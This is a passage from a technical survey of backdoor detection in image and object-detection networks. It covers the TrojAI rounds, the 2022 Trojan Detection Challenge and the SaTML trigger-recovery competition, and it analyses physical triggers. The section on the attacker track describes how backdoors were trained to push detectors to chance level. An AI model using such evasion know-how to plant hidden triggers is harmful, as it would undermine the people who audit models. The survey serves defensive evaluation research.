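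The conditions also make trial and error much less useful. Suppose a model has 100 classes, and its trigger works only on one source class, in one of four positions and in one of ten colours. Someone who knew the exact shape but chose everything else at random would activate the backdoor in about one attempt out of 4,000. With an ordinary BadNets patch, they would only have to put it in the right place.

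### The best scores

Reese and colleagues give results for trigger inversion by three teams. The table shows the team with the highest ROC-AUC in each image-classification round.

| Round | Highest ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | 0.30 | Purdue |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.34 | Purdue |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.32 | Purdue |
| February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.34 | SRI |
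| September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.48 | SRI |

The top score did not fall in August 2020, when the competition added filter triggers, so a team could prepare for filters and still do well. Filters may still have been harder to detect than polygons, since the teams had also had time to improve their detectors, which could have hidden the difference. The target in the early rounds was a cross-entropy of 0.345, about half the score for guessing, and the leading entries in the first four rounds all met it.

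The task was not easy for everyone. The third team, from Indiana University Bloomington, had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 in August 2020, 0.65 in December and 0.61 in February 2021. Its cross-entropy in August was 6.19, nearly nine times the score from answering 0.5 for every model, so the team must have been very confident in many wrong answers.

The drop to 0.86 in September 2022 reflects only the trigger-inversion entry in the table. The evaluators later analysed 96 detectors from six teams in that round and found a mean ROC-AUC of 0.924 and a mean cross-entropy of 0.361. The best team, PL-GIFT, averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.959 over 19 detectors. ICSI's team, which specialised in weight analysis, averaged 0.911 over 18.

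These averages are higher than they would be across all submissions, because the evaluators selected only detectors that reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85, had a cross-entropy below 0.5, and could process more than half of the models. The 96 detectors are also far from independent, because teams submitted many versions of their programs and 57 detectors came from three teams whose names link them to the same contractor, Perspecta.

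It is hard to tell how much the detectors improved over the five rounds. *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard* (Majurski, 2022) announced the last round as a return to image classification to capture progress since February 2021. The evaluators tried to run the earlier detectors on the new models, but the detectors could not load them because the underlying software had changed. The scores from the two rounds therefore come from different detectors tested on different models.

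### Trying detectors on other rounds

A high score on hidden test models shows that a detector works on new models built in the same way. To test whether detectors also work on models built differently, the evaluators ran detectors from the August, December and February rounds on the models from all three. Reese and colleagues describe the results as follows.

| Detectors submitted in | Team | On August models | On December models | On February models |
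|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| December 2020 | UC San Diego | Poor | Good | Poor |
| December 2020 | Purdue | Good for several detectors | Good | Poor |
| February 2021 | SRI | Poor | Poor | Good |
| February 2021 | Purdue | Good for some detectors | Fair for some detectors | Good |

Purdue's detectors became more general over time. Its August detectors failed on the February models, but some of its February detectors did well on the August models. SRI had the best score in February, but its February detectors did poorly on both earlier rounds. Someone choosing a detector from the February leaderboard alone would not have known this.

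New trigger types cannot explain all of these failures. The August and December rounds both used polygons and filters, yet the San Diego team's December detectors did poorly on the August models. The cause was probably another difference between the rounds, such as adversarial training. A detector can rely on how the models were trained as well as on their triggers. Adding more trigger types to a benchmark would not correct this if all the models were still trained the same way.

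The evaluators scored these tests by cross-entropy, so some detectors may have ranked the unfamiliar models more accurately than their scores suggest. A buyer would still have had trouble using these detectors, since a probability that indicates a backdoor in one set of models might mean little in another.

The evaluators also found that detectors in the February round often did better on the published training models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. After a weak first entry, Purdue submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden ones, and met the target. The evaluators found no comparable gap between the test and holdout models, so the teams had probably not overfit to the test set through repeated submissions.

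### Which triggers the detectors missed

The evaluators had recorded dozens of settings for every model, including its network design, number of classes and triggers. To find out which settings affected detection, they trained a decision tree for each detector to predict whether the detector would be right. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the model has more than 15 classes. The evaluators then estimated how much each setting shifted the tree's prediction.

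For February 2021, this analysis covered 14 detectors from two teams. Network design and the choice of road photographs each shifted accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Models that responded less reliably to their own triggers were harder to detect. Reese and colleagues do not mention the type of trigger among the factors that mattered. They contradict themselves about the fraction of images with the trigger. In the results, they write that detection gets harder as the trigger appears in more of the data, but in their conclusions they list low trigger fractions among the difficult cases. The analysis therefore does not establish whether poisoning more of the data helps or hinders detection.

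The September 2022 round had a better-balanced set of models, and trigger type had a large effect on detection accuracy. Accuracy was more than 20% lower when a backdoored model had no Instagram trigger, though Reese and colleagues do not specify whether they mean percentage points. Instagram triggers that covered only part of the image were also harder to detect than those that covered all of it. The researchers suggest that a filter over the whole image may be a poor way to evade detection, because subtle local changes are harder to find.

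The other effects they report from that round put this one in proportion.

| Setting | Easier models | Harder models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | More than 15 (87% accuracy) | Fewer than 15 (76%) |
| Probability of fog in the images | Low (87%) | High (84%) |
| Probability of rain in the images | Low (85%) | High (83%) |
| Learning rate in training | Low | High (about 3% less accurate) |
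| Network design, for Indiana's detectors | ResNet-50 (95%) | MobileNet v2 (67%) |

Across all teams, trigger type affected accuracy more than any other setting for which a difference in accuracy is reported. For some teams, the network design mattered just as much. Indiana's detectors correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 models but only two thirds of the MobileNet models, while SRI's did about equally well on both.

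Some researchers had expected the opposite result. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) proposes a weight-based detector and tests it on TrojAI models. It calls filters a more complicated attack than the common localised triggers, because a filter changes the whole image and affects each image differently. Reese and colleagues likewise describe Instagram triggers as a challenge for methods that look for compact patches. But by September 2022, the teams had had two years to prepare for filters.

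The localised filters change colours much as the whole-image filters do but, like the polygons, they were harder to detect. This suggests that the area a trigger covers matters in itself, and that a small area helped the attacker in this round. If only the polygons had been hard to detect, the cause could have been something particular to them, such as their random shapes and colours.

### Why the filters may have been easier

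One likely explanation is that the teams knew which filters to look for. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a detector designed for TrojAI's two trigger types. It changes images and observes the model's outputs, without access to the model's weights. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on TrojAI models with 5 to 25 classes.

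The detector searches for polygons first. The trigger's position, shape, size, colour and rotation are unknown, so the detector tries different combinations and checks whether the model's answers shift towards one class. Colour alone can take 256 × 256 × 256 values, or nearly 17 million. The detector cannot try them all, so it approximates the trigger, which works only if the model responds to something similar.

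If the detector finds no polygon, it looks for filters, which is much simpler because Zhang and colleagues assume that the possible filters are known. The detector applies each of the five filters to the clean example images and checks whether the model now classifies images of one class as another. Each pair of classes takes five tests, one of which uses exactly the right trigger. A model with 25 classes has 600 pairs of source and target, but the detector can apply each filter to each class once and see which target the images move to, so it only has to try 25 × 5 = 125 combinations of class and filter.

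Zhang and colleagues also found that a polygon sometimes activated a filter backdoor, but no filter activated a polygon backdoor. Either stage could therefore catch a filter backdoor, but only the first could catch a polygon backdoor. Their experiments used models like those of August 2020, so they do not prove that the September 2022 detectors succeeded for the same reason. But they show how a trigger that changes every pixel can be easier to find than a small one.

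The number of triggers may also have helped. Some models in September 2022 had two or four, and a detector has to find only one to give the right answer. A model with one filter and three difficult polygons is easy for a detector that is good at filters. The 20% gap therefore compares models that have no filter with models that have at least one, some of which may also have polygons.

The conditions on the triggers seem to explain less of the difficulty than one might expect. Reese and colleagues report that the number of triggers and "any particular trigger configuration" each changed accuracy by 2% or less. If "configuration" includes the conditions on position, colour and texture, those conditions made little difference to the detectors analysed. The polygons may have been hard to detect mainly because they were small and varied.

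These findings are compatible with the earlier experiment, in which K-Arm succeeded on BadNets patches and failed on filters. But in TrojAI, many patches worked on only one class, and the teams could add a separate test for filters. How easy a patch is to detect depends on which classes it works on and what the detector's designers expect, so it can't be predicted from the patch's appearance alone.

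### Labelled examples and simple attacks

The September 2022 teams had 288 labeled training models from the same distribution as the test models. A detector could learn from them how a TrojAI filter changes a network, even if nobody programmed it to look for one. Someone checking a model downloaded from the internet has no labeled models from the same attacker. An unfamiliar filter might be much harder to detect than those in the competition. The September results cannot settle this because the training and test models came from the same distribution.

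The analysis is also correlational. The evaluators looked for patterns across models that differed in many settings at once, rather than replacing one model's filter with a polygon and keeping everything else the same. They planned this round to balance several of those settings, which makes the result more credible than those from February 2021, but even a balanced set covers only a tiny part of the possible combinations. For February, they estimated that about 900 million models were possible, and they had analysed around 300.

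The number of detectors makes the evidence look more precise than it is. Reese and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy, plus or minus 0.5, on models with more than 15 classes. That margin would be about right for 17,000 independent judgements, but the 96 detectors all judged the same 216 models, of which only about 108 had backdoors. By the same calculation, the figure for models with fewer than 15 classes comes from about 30 models. If a few of these were unusual, nearly every detector could have failed on them.

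Some findings also changed between rounds. In February 2021, models with lower accuracy were harder to detect, but in September 2022, models with higher accuracy were harder. The detectors, network designs and datasets had all changed by then, so both findings may be correct. The effect of trigger type was larger and is less likely to be due to chance, but it was found in only one round and may not recur in the next.

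Even counting both polygons and filters, the five rounds covered a narrow range of attacks. They included no clean-label poisoning, blended pictures, sinusoidal stripes, warps or patterns made separately for each image. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many of TrojAI's early rounds focused on simple attacks and that they did only limited work on more advanced ones.

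## Other image contests: the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and the SaTML trigger-recovery competition

Two other image-model competitions tested things that TrojAI's rounds did not. For the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, the organisers trained backdoored models specifically to evade detectors. In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, entrants had to show people what the trigger looked like.

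### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge ran from July to November and had a $50,000 prize pool. The question posed on its official website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), is how hard it is to detect hidden behaviour "that is trying to stay hidden". *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,210 submissions from 70 teams.

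The organisers trained 8,000 networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. They used only two kinds of trigger, based on the BadNets patch and the blended attack. Each patch was a random pattern of pixels with its own position and size, and each blended trigger was random noise over the whole image. Every trigger made the network assign images from any class to one target class.

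| Task | Networks | Triggers | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag backdoored networks | 3,000, half with backdoors | Half patches, half blended | ROC-AUC of 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target class | 2,000, all with backdoors | Half patches, half blended | 55.7% correct | 98.6% correct |
| Locate the trigger | 2,000, all with backdoors | Patches only | Overlap of 6.6% | 28.4% |
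| Flag networks in the final round | 1,000, half with backdoors | Half patches, half blended | ROC-AUC of 0.603 | 1.00 |

This test is more balanced than most because it splits its backdoors equally between patches and blended triggers, as the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page also describes. But patches still account for 4,000 of the 6,000 backdoored networks, because one task used only patches. That task was to mark where the trigger appears in the image, which wouldn't be useful for a blended trigger because it covers the whole image.

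Neural Cleanse was the best baseline in all four rows, and the winners beat it easily. The winner in the first row, a team called Exness, calculated simple statistics from the weights in each layer and trained a simple model to predict from them whether a network had a backdoor. On most of the datasets, its detector didn't search for a trigger. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that this worked, because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels, and a backdoor might have been hard to detect among the weights. Most winners used different methods for different datasets, and some used trigger inversion.

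*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) showed that even a linear classifier, which just adds up weighted inputs, does well on this challenge and on TrojAI's models. But it needs enough representative models to train on, and it can perform worse when the kind of model changes, as happened in one TrojAI round.

Two of the competition's rules make its scores hard to apply to a single downloaded model. Teams in the detection task had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from. They could also analyse the test networks as a group, which someone checking one model cannot do. If half the networks in a group have backdoors, clustering may reveal two obvious sets even when no single network looks suspicious.

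### Training a backdoor to escape detection

The challenge also had a track for attackers. The organisers gave each team 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target class, and the team had to train 200 digit classifiers to match, with an average ASR of at least 97%. Teams could train the networks however they liked but could not choose the triggers, so entries differed only in their training.

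The competition server ran three detectors on the submitted networks:

- MNTD learns to recognise backdoored networks from their answers to specially designed inputs. The server trained it on some of the team's own networks and tested it on the rest.
- A second detector relied on the networks' accuracy.
- A third added random triggers to images and checked whether the answers tended towards one class, because many ordinary backdoors also respond to triggers that are only roughly right.

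A team's score was the highest ROC-AUC that any of the three achieved, so a low score was good.

The organisers' own method, which they also used for the detection task, adds the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean network. The fine-tuning penalises the network for differing too much from clean networks and trains it to behave normally when given the wrong trigger. In an accompanying study, Mazeika and colleagues found that existing detectors did much worse on these backdoors than on ordinary ones. The results from the attackers' track were stronger still.

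| How the backdoors were trained | Highest ROC-AUC among the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.941 |
| The organisers' evasive method | 0.739 |
| Third-placed team (HRI) | 0.542 |
| Second-placed team (NJUST) | 0.526 |
| Winner (Di Tang) | 0.493 |

Changing the training reduced detection from nearly perfect to chance level. This is cleaner evidence than the earlier comparisons of BadNets with other attacks, where the training and labels often changed along with the trigger. It also agrees with what TrojAI's teams found about backdoors trained to ignore slightly wrong triggers.

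The winning score exaggerates how well the backdoors were hidden. If a detector's ROC-AUC is far below 0.5, a defender can reverse its ranking, which turns a score of 0.2 into 0.8. The organisers had not foreseen that teams would have an incentive to push two of the detectors below 0.5. But Mazeika and colleagues report that all the winning methods still beat the organisers' baseline after allowing for this. The winning methods also reduced MNTD, which is good at detecting ordinary backdoors, to chance.

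In the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to train new digit classifiers, and the other teams tried to detect them. The Trojan Detection Challenge's notice *Final Round Dataset* explains that the mix of triggers and target classes stayed the same and that the main change was the method of planting the backdoor. There was no new training set. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603, and MNTD and ABS were at chance. But two teams scored a perfect 1.00, one of them with a classifier that read the network's weights directly.

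So new detectors easily found backdoors that were almost undetectable with the old ones. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights. That is possible, but the final round used only small digit-recognition networks. The backdoored networks had also been fine-tuned. If the clean ones had no similar second stage of training, a weight-based detector might have partly detected the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor.

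### The SaTML competition: showing people the trigger

The SaTML competition used a single ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with 16 backdoors. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built this network in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* to test interpretability tools, which are meant to help people understand what a network has learned. They fine-tuned it on poisoned ImageNet photographs, and its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

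| Type | Triggers | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object, disclosed | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |
| Natural object, secret | Spoon, carrot, chair, potted plant | 18–40% |

The patches were much larger than a BadNets square, each measuring 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 8% of the area. Casper, Li and colleagues put them in random positions, varied their colours, added noise and blurred their edges, so that the network would not simply learn to detect sharp edges. They made the style triggers with a program that redraws a photograph in the texture of another picture, such as elephant skin. For the natural-object triggers, they changed only the labels. For instance, they relabelled photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada".

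Two of the patches and two of the styles worked on only one source class. The strawberry, for example, turned red wolves into geese but was supposed to have no effect on other animals.

Entrants knew the target class of each backdoor, and they knew 12 of the triggers. For each of these triggers, they had to produce ten images or captions that would help other people recognise it. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose from eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. The score to beat was 49%, which Casper, Li and colleagues had reached by showing people the output of nine tools at once.

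*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the four main entries. The winner, RFLA-Gen2 by Yun and colleagues, set a new record. It trains an image generator to draw patches that push the network towards the target class. FEUD came second, followed by TextCAVs and Prototype Generation, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

### Recognition rates by trigger type

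FEUD comes from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also helped evaluate detectors for TrojAI. FEUD first searches for a patch that makes the network predict the target class, with a penalty if the patch looks like the target class itself. An image-to-text program then describes the patch, and an image generator uses the patch and the description to produce a clearer picture. In the code by Moore and Shriver, the default patch size is 64 by 64 pixels, the same as in the competition.

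Reese and colleagues give the share of people who recognised each trigger from FEUD's pictures.

| Type | Recognition rates |
|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% |
| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% |
| Natural object | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% |

The descriptions from the second step help explain the failures. FEUD described the jaguar style as a dog standing in the grass with a toy. The target class was the vizsla, a dog breed, so the search had probably found features of the target instead of the trigger. For the apple, FEUD described someone holding a blue and green object, and people did worse than chance. The strawberry result is odder, because FEUD correctly described a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it, but only 17% of people chose the strawberry.

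Patches that work on any image may be easier to recover than those that work on only one source class. The two that FEUD recovered well work on any image, while the green star and the strawberry each work on one source class. People who saw the output of all nine earlier tools averaged 72% on the first pair and 45% on the second. However, an earlier version of the winning entry did much better on the strawberry than on the clownfish, and four patches are too few to settle the question.

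The next table compares FEUD with some of the tools that Casper, Li and colleagues had tested before the competition. The figure for each trigger type is an average over four triggers.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEUD | 59% | 13% | 63% | 45% |
| Nine earlier tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| RFLA-Perturb, which adjusts an image generator to draw patches | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
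| TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |

Style triggers were by far the hardest for the better tools, which did no better than guessing on them. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had singled out styles as the most difficult triggers and encouraged methods suited to them, but Casper, Yun and colleagues still concluded after the competition that styles "remain elusive". They suggest that the tools may be unable to reveal a style, or that people may be unable to recognise one from the pictures.

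The tools' design probably contributed, because FEUD, RFLA-Perturb and the winning entry all produce patches, and a patch can show only a sample of a texture that the attacker applies to the whole image. TABOR did better on styles than on patches, perhaps because Casper, Li and colleagues let it change the whole image when the trigger was a style. But they saw no convincing evidence that TABOR worked, and most of its success came from two or three triggers.

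TABOR also did poorly on patches. Its inventors had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels and had trouble with larger, more complex ones. Casper, Li and colleagues first reproduced its success on a small fixed square, then adjusted its settings for larger and more varied patches on ImageNet, but people could recognise only a fifth of them.

With several tools, natural objects were easier to recognise than patches, even though their attack success rates were less than half as high. The survey and the tools may explain this, rather than how well the triggers were hidden in the network. The survey offered written answers for natural objects but pictures for patches and styles, so the questions differed as well as the triggers. Image generators are also trained on ordinary photographs, so they may draw a sandwich more easily than an emoji.

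The four secret triggers better test whether a method can find something unfamiliar, because entrants could not check their pictures against the answers. The winning team and Angus Nicolson, who developed TextCAVs, guessed all four. The FEUD and Prototype Generation teams each guessed three, and a fifth entrant guessed one. All four triggers were natural objects, though, so these results don't show how well the methods find patches or styles.

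Both methods that found all four compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs measures how strongly a concept, given as a word, affects a network's score for a class, and looks for concepts that affect the backdoored network's score but not an ordinary ImageNet model's. Users can also test ideas interactively (*TextCAVs*, 2024). A suitable clean model is easy to find for ImageNet, but one may not exist for a company's private classifier.

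### Why recovering the trigger is harder than flagging the model

A detector can flag a model without any information about the trigger. In the 2022 challenge, the best teams identified nearly every backdoored network and its target class, but the best overlap score for locating a patch was only 28.4%. Two patches of equal size get that score when they share about 44% of their area. A backdoor sometimes responds to patterns the attacker didn't intend, which can make the true patch hard to identify. The organisers had trained their networks not to respond to wrong triggers, so this should have been less of a problem than usual.

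Entrants at SaTML had even more help, because they already knew that the network had backdoors and which classes were the targets, and survey participants had only eight answers to choose from. Most entries still failed to beat 49%. In another experiment, Casper, Li and colleagues gave 16 tools images that already contained a patch trigger and tested whether the tools would highlight it. Most struggled to do better than a program that marks edges.

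FEUD's 45% score and the 0.9998 ROC-AUC of the best detector in the 2022 challenge do not show that the SaTML backdoors were harder to detect. FEUD could explain a trigger poorly and still provide enough evidence to flag a model.

### One pooled score or a score for each type

FEUD's average of 45% does not reflect its performance on any of the three types. It averaged 61% without the four styles and 13% on the styles alone, about the same as guessing. An engineer who saw only the overall average might try to improve the quality of the pictures, when the more urgent problem is that the method does not work on styles.

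The 2022 challenge published one ROC-AUC for patches and blended triggers together. How much this hides depends on the score. When half of the backdoored networks have each type, the overall figure is the average of the two separate ones:

overall ROC-AUC = (ROC-AUC for patches + ROC-AUC for blended triggers) / 2

The winner's 0.9998 means it scored at least 0.9996 on each trigger type, so a breakdown by type would add almost nothing. A breakdown could completely change the interpretation of Neural Cleanse's 0.737. The method might have scored 0.737 on both types, or 0.974 on patches and 0.5, no better than chance, on blended triggers. The second possibility is plausible because Neural Cleanse relies on small masks, but the special training could have made the patches hard to find as well.

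Separate scores for each trigger type also require enough examples of each. With 100 people in each survey, the standard error for a single SaTML trigger is at most five percentage points, but FEUD's rates for the four patches ranged from 17% to 92%. The gap between its averages for patches (59%) and natural objects (63%) could easily disappear if four different triggers of each type were used. The 2022 challenge had hundreds of networks with each type of trigger, enough for a much more reliable comparison. Its organisers planned to report target-class prediction accuracy separately for each dataset, and could have done the same for trigger types without training more networks.

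## Physical and natural cases: whether the patch is a realistic threat

The main practical argument for testing patches first is that an attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign without touching the car that will photograph it. To apply a colour filter or a slight warp, the attacker normally has to alter the photograph after it is taken, which requires access to the car's software. This argument applies best to systems that photograph physical objects, and it supports tests with real stickers more than tests with the digital squares that most benchmarks use.

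### Why a sticker is easier to use than a filter

*Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) argues that the distance to a traffic sign, the camera angle and the light can easily destroy a faint or subtle trigger in the photograph. It concludes that patches are the more likely physical danger, and so evaluates its own defence on two patch attacks. *FIDA* (2026) adds that compression, motion blur and noise reduction tend to remove fine patterns before the model receives the image.

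The argument is weaker when the attacker supplies the image file. Someone who uploads a photograph to a website controls every pixel and can add a filter as easily as a patch. Stamping a patch digitally also requires access to the pixels, so a BadNets test on CIFAR-10 is no more physical than a test that warps the image.

Some physical triggers are not patches. The rotation trigger that Xu and colleagues tested could work on a real sign if someone tilted it, although *CIS-BA* (2025) points out that few kinds of object can be rotated this way in the real world. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, and describes earlier attacks that used traffic cones, footballs and laser points. It lists as one drawback of ordinary objects that a cone or a sticker affects every target once it is in place, so the attacker can't easily choose when to strike.

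### Patches in object detection

The argument for patches is strongest for object detectors, which find objects in an image and draw a labelled box around each. According to Reese and colleagues, most backdoors in these models use patches because the models mainly detect physical objects. An attacker can stick a patch to an object, but a trigger that covered the whole image would require changing the entire scene.

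Backdoors in object detectors are hard to find even when the trigger is a patch. A backdoor can change an object's label, hide the object, move its box or add a box where there is no object. SSD, a common object detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for each image and discards all but about eight. A search for the trigger has to cover which object the attack affects, which label it produces and where the patch goes. Reese and colleagues report that several scanners designed for image classifiers, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

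*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) made the search much smaller, and a scan takes about seven minutes. It first picks the pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to involve. It then tries patches near existing objects, because distant patches seldom have a consistent effect, and concentrates on the boxes that respond most. It treats a moved box as two label changes, in which the original box becomes background and a hidden box beside it becomes an object.

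ODSCAN averaged 0.94 detection accuracy on 594 TrojAI models, 304 of them clean. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 0.61, not much better than the 0.51 from calling every model clean. In the second and harder of TrojAI's two object-detection rounds, ODSCAN had a ROC-AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next best entry and 0.694 for the best one based on weight analysis. Cheng and colleagues think weight analysis struggled partly because the teams had only 185 models to learn from.

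Methods that worked on patches in classifiers mostly failed on patches in object detectors. ODSCAN's score applies only to patches, because it assumes a small trigger and searches only for polygons. ODSCAN also needs access to the model's weights. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes defences in this area as "still in their infancy".

### Everyday objects as triggers

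In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Emily Wenger and colleagues tested whether a person could activate a backdoor by wearing an object. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects, taking 3,205 photographs in all. They trained face recognisers to identify the ten people, using training data in which a quarter of the photographs were poisoned and had their labels changed as in BadNets.

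The table gives the range of attack success rates across three kinds of network, followed by the results of four defences. The result for Neural Cleanse is the share of backdoored models it detected, while the results for the other three are the share of poisoned or triggered photographs they caught.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
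|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 96–100% | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 95–99% | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 95–99% | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Earrings | 58–85% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

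Six of the seven objects worked well, although the dots reduced clean accuracy to 90% on two of the networks. The earrings failed because of where people wear them. Face recognisers rely mostly on the middle of the face, and when Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings there, the attack's success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Sunglasses and bandanas became less effective when moved off the face, so a physical trigger's position can matter as much as its appearance.

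None of the defences was reliable. Neural Cleanse detected 10 of the 60 backdoored models (ten per trigger), and nine of those used dots or tape, the plainest stickers in the set. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs. Retraining without the images that Spectral Signatures flagged lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Wenger and colleagues explain that real objects activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces, so poisoned photographs do not stand out inside the network. STRIP, which blends each input with other images to check whether the trigger still controls the answer, can miss real objects because they tend to fade when blended.

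The amount of poison may also have contributed to the failures. The training set had about 430 clean photographs, or 43 per person. If a quarter of the training data is poisoned, about 143 poisoned photographs carry the target person's label, more than three times the number of genuine ones. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures normally look for a suspicious minority within a class, but here the poison was the majority. The table of detection rates also gives no results for a stamped digital patch. The results therefore show that these two defences failed in this setting, but not how much of the failure was due to the objects. Excess poison does not affect Neural Cleanse in the same way, because it examines only the finished model.

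*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) goes further and describes physical triggers as different enough to resist every defence aimed at digital ones, but the 60% detection rate for dots is an exception.

That work also helps explain why benchmarks seldom include physical triggers. Researchers need many photographs of the same object alongside different people or things, and these take a long time to collect. The work proposes searching existing collections such as ImageNet for objects that already appear together, then changing the labels. The natural-object triggers in the SaTML competition worked this way. Wenger and colleagues found another shortcut, at least for sunglasses and bandanas. A network trained on photographs with the object pasted in digitally also responded to people wearing the real object.

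### How a real trigger differs from a stamped one

A sticker covers one region of the image, like a benchmark patch, but it does not produce the same pixels each time. It looks smaller from further away, its shape changes with the angle, and shadows change its colour. This variation matters for the attack as well as the defence, because a model trained on a fixed stamp may not respond to the version a camera captures.

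Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained an object detector with a patch in the top left corner of each image, then tested the patch at 144 positions across the image. The average attack success rate was only about 4%. Within a small area around the original corner, it was 13% for a patch 10 pixels wide and 51% for one 50 pixels wide. Changing the size of the patch after training also made it less effective. To address this, they used a mug as the trigger, photographed it from several angles and inserted it at many sizes and positions in the training images.

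Tests with printed patches support the same conclusion. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), the BadNets sticker was much less effective at an angle or when the target was off centre. A sticker resembling a QR code, designed for the paper's own attack, worked more consistently. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work by Doan and colleagues, who found that attacks trained with synthetic triggers transferred poorly to real traffic signs, and who improved the transfer by adding pictures of physical triggers to the training data.

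Adversarial patches, which fool a model that has no backdoor, provide similar evidence. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested two methods of making them on two object detectors. Digital patches reduced the detectors' average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 and from 0.98 to 0.77. When the researchers printed and photographed the same patches, the averages rose back to 0.88 and 0.93. A backdoor attacker has an advantage here because the training data can include the trigger under many conditions.

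With suitable training, physical triggers can be robust. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Al-Sarawi, Nepal and Abbott (2022) used natural objects as triggers to hide things from four object detectors. They report that in 19 videos, with about 11,800 frames, the attack withstood movement, bending, and changes in distance, angle and lighting.

Backdoor research on faces has also moved towards triggers that people wear. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) lists makeup, hats and glasses among recent triggers. *FIDA*, which uses makeup and eyebrow shape, argues that such features should survive capture by a camera better than fine digital patterns, but acknowledges that this alone does not prove they work in uncontrolled conditions.

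Defences designed for these triggers have had some success. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for naming the object that activates a backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method's top five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. The tests used a single compromised network, so it is hard to know how well the method would work on others.

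The robust version of a physical trigger may be the more important one for a benchmark to test. Trigger inversion usually searches for one pattern at one position. If a model responds to a mug from any angle and at any size, there are more patterns for the search to find, but none of them has to match the one the attacker used.

### Natural trojans

A detector that looks for small, effective patches will sometimes find one in a clean model. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a downloaded ImageNet classifier in which nobody had planted a backdoor. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels, resembling a junco's eyes and beak, made the model label 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos. The two birds look similar, and the patch supplied features that the model used to distinguish them. This kind of weakness is called a natural trojan.

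TrojAI's traffic signs had the same problem. One clean model from the August 2020 round had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS, the scanner that looks for neurons responsible for a backdoor, found a patch resembling one of the symbols and flagged the model. Neural Cleanse flagged it too. Liu, Shen and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in that round had natural triggers hard to distinguish from planted ones.

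Restricting the search to very small patches would avoid many of these false alarms but miss larger planted triggers. By their measurements, the polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. NIST's documentation implies larger ones, perhaps because its percentages refer to the sign and not the whole image. When they let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

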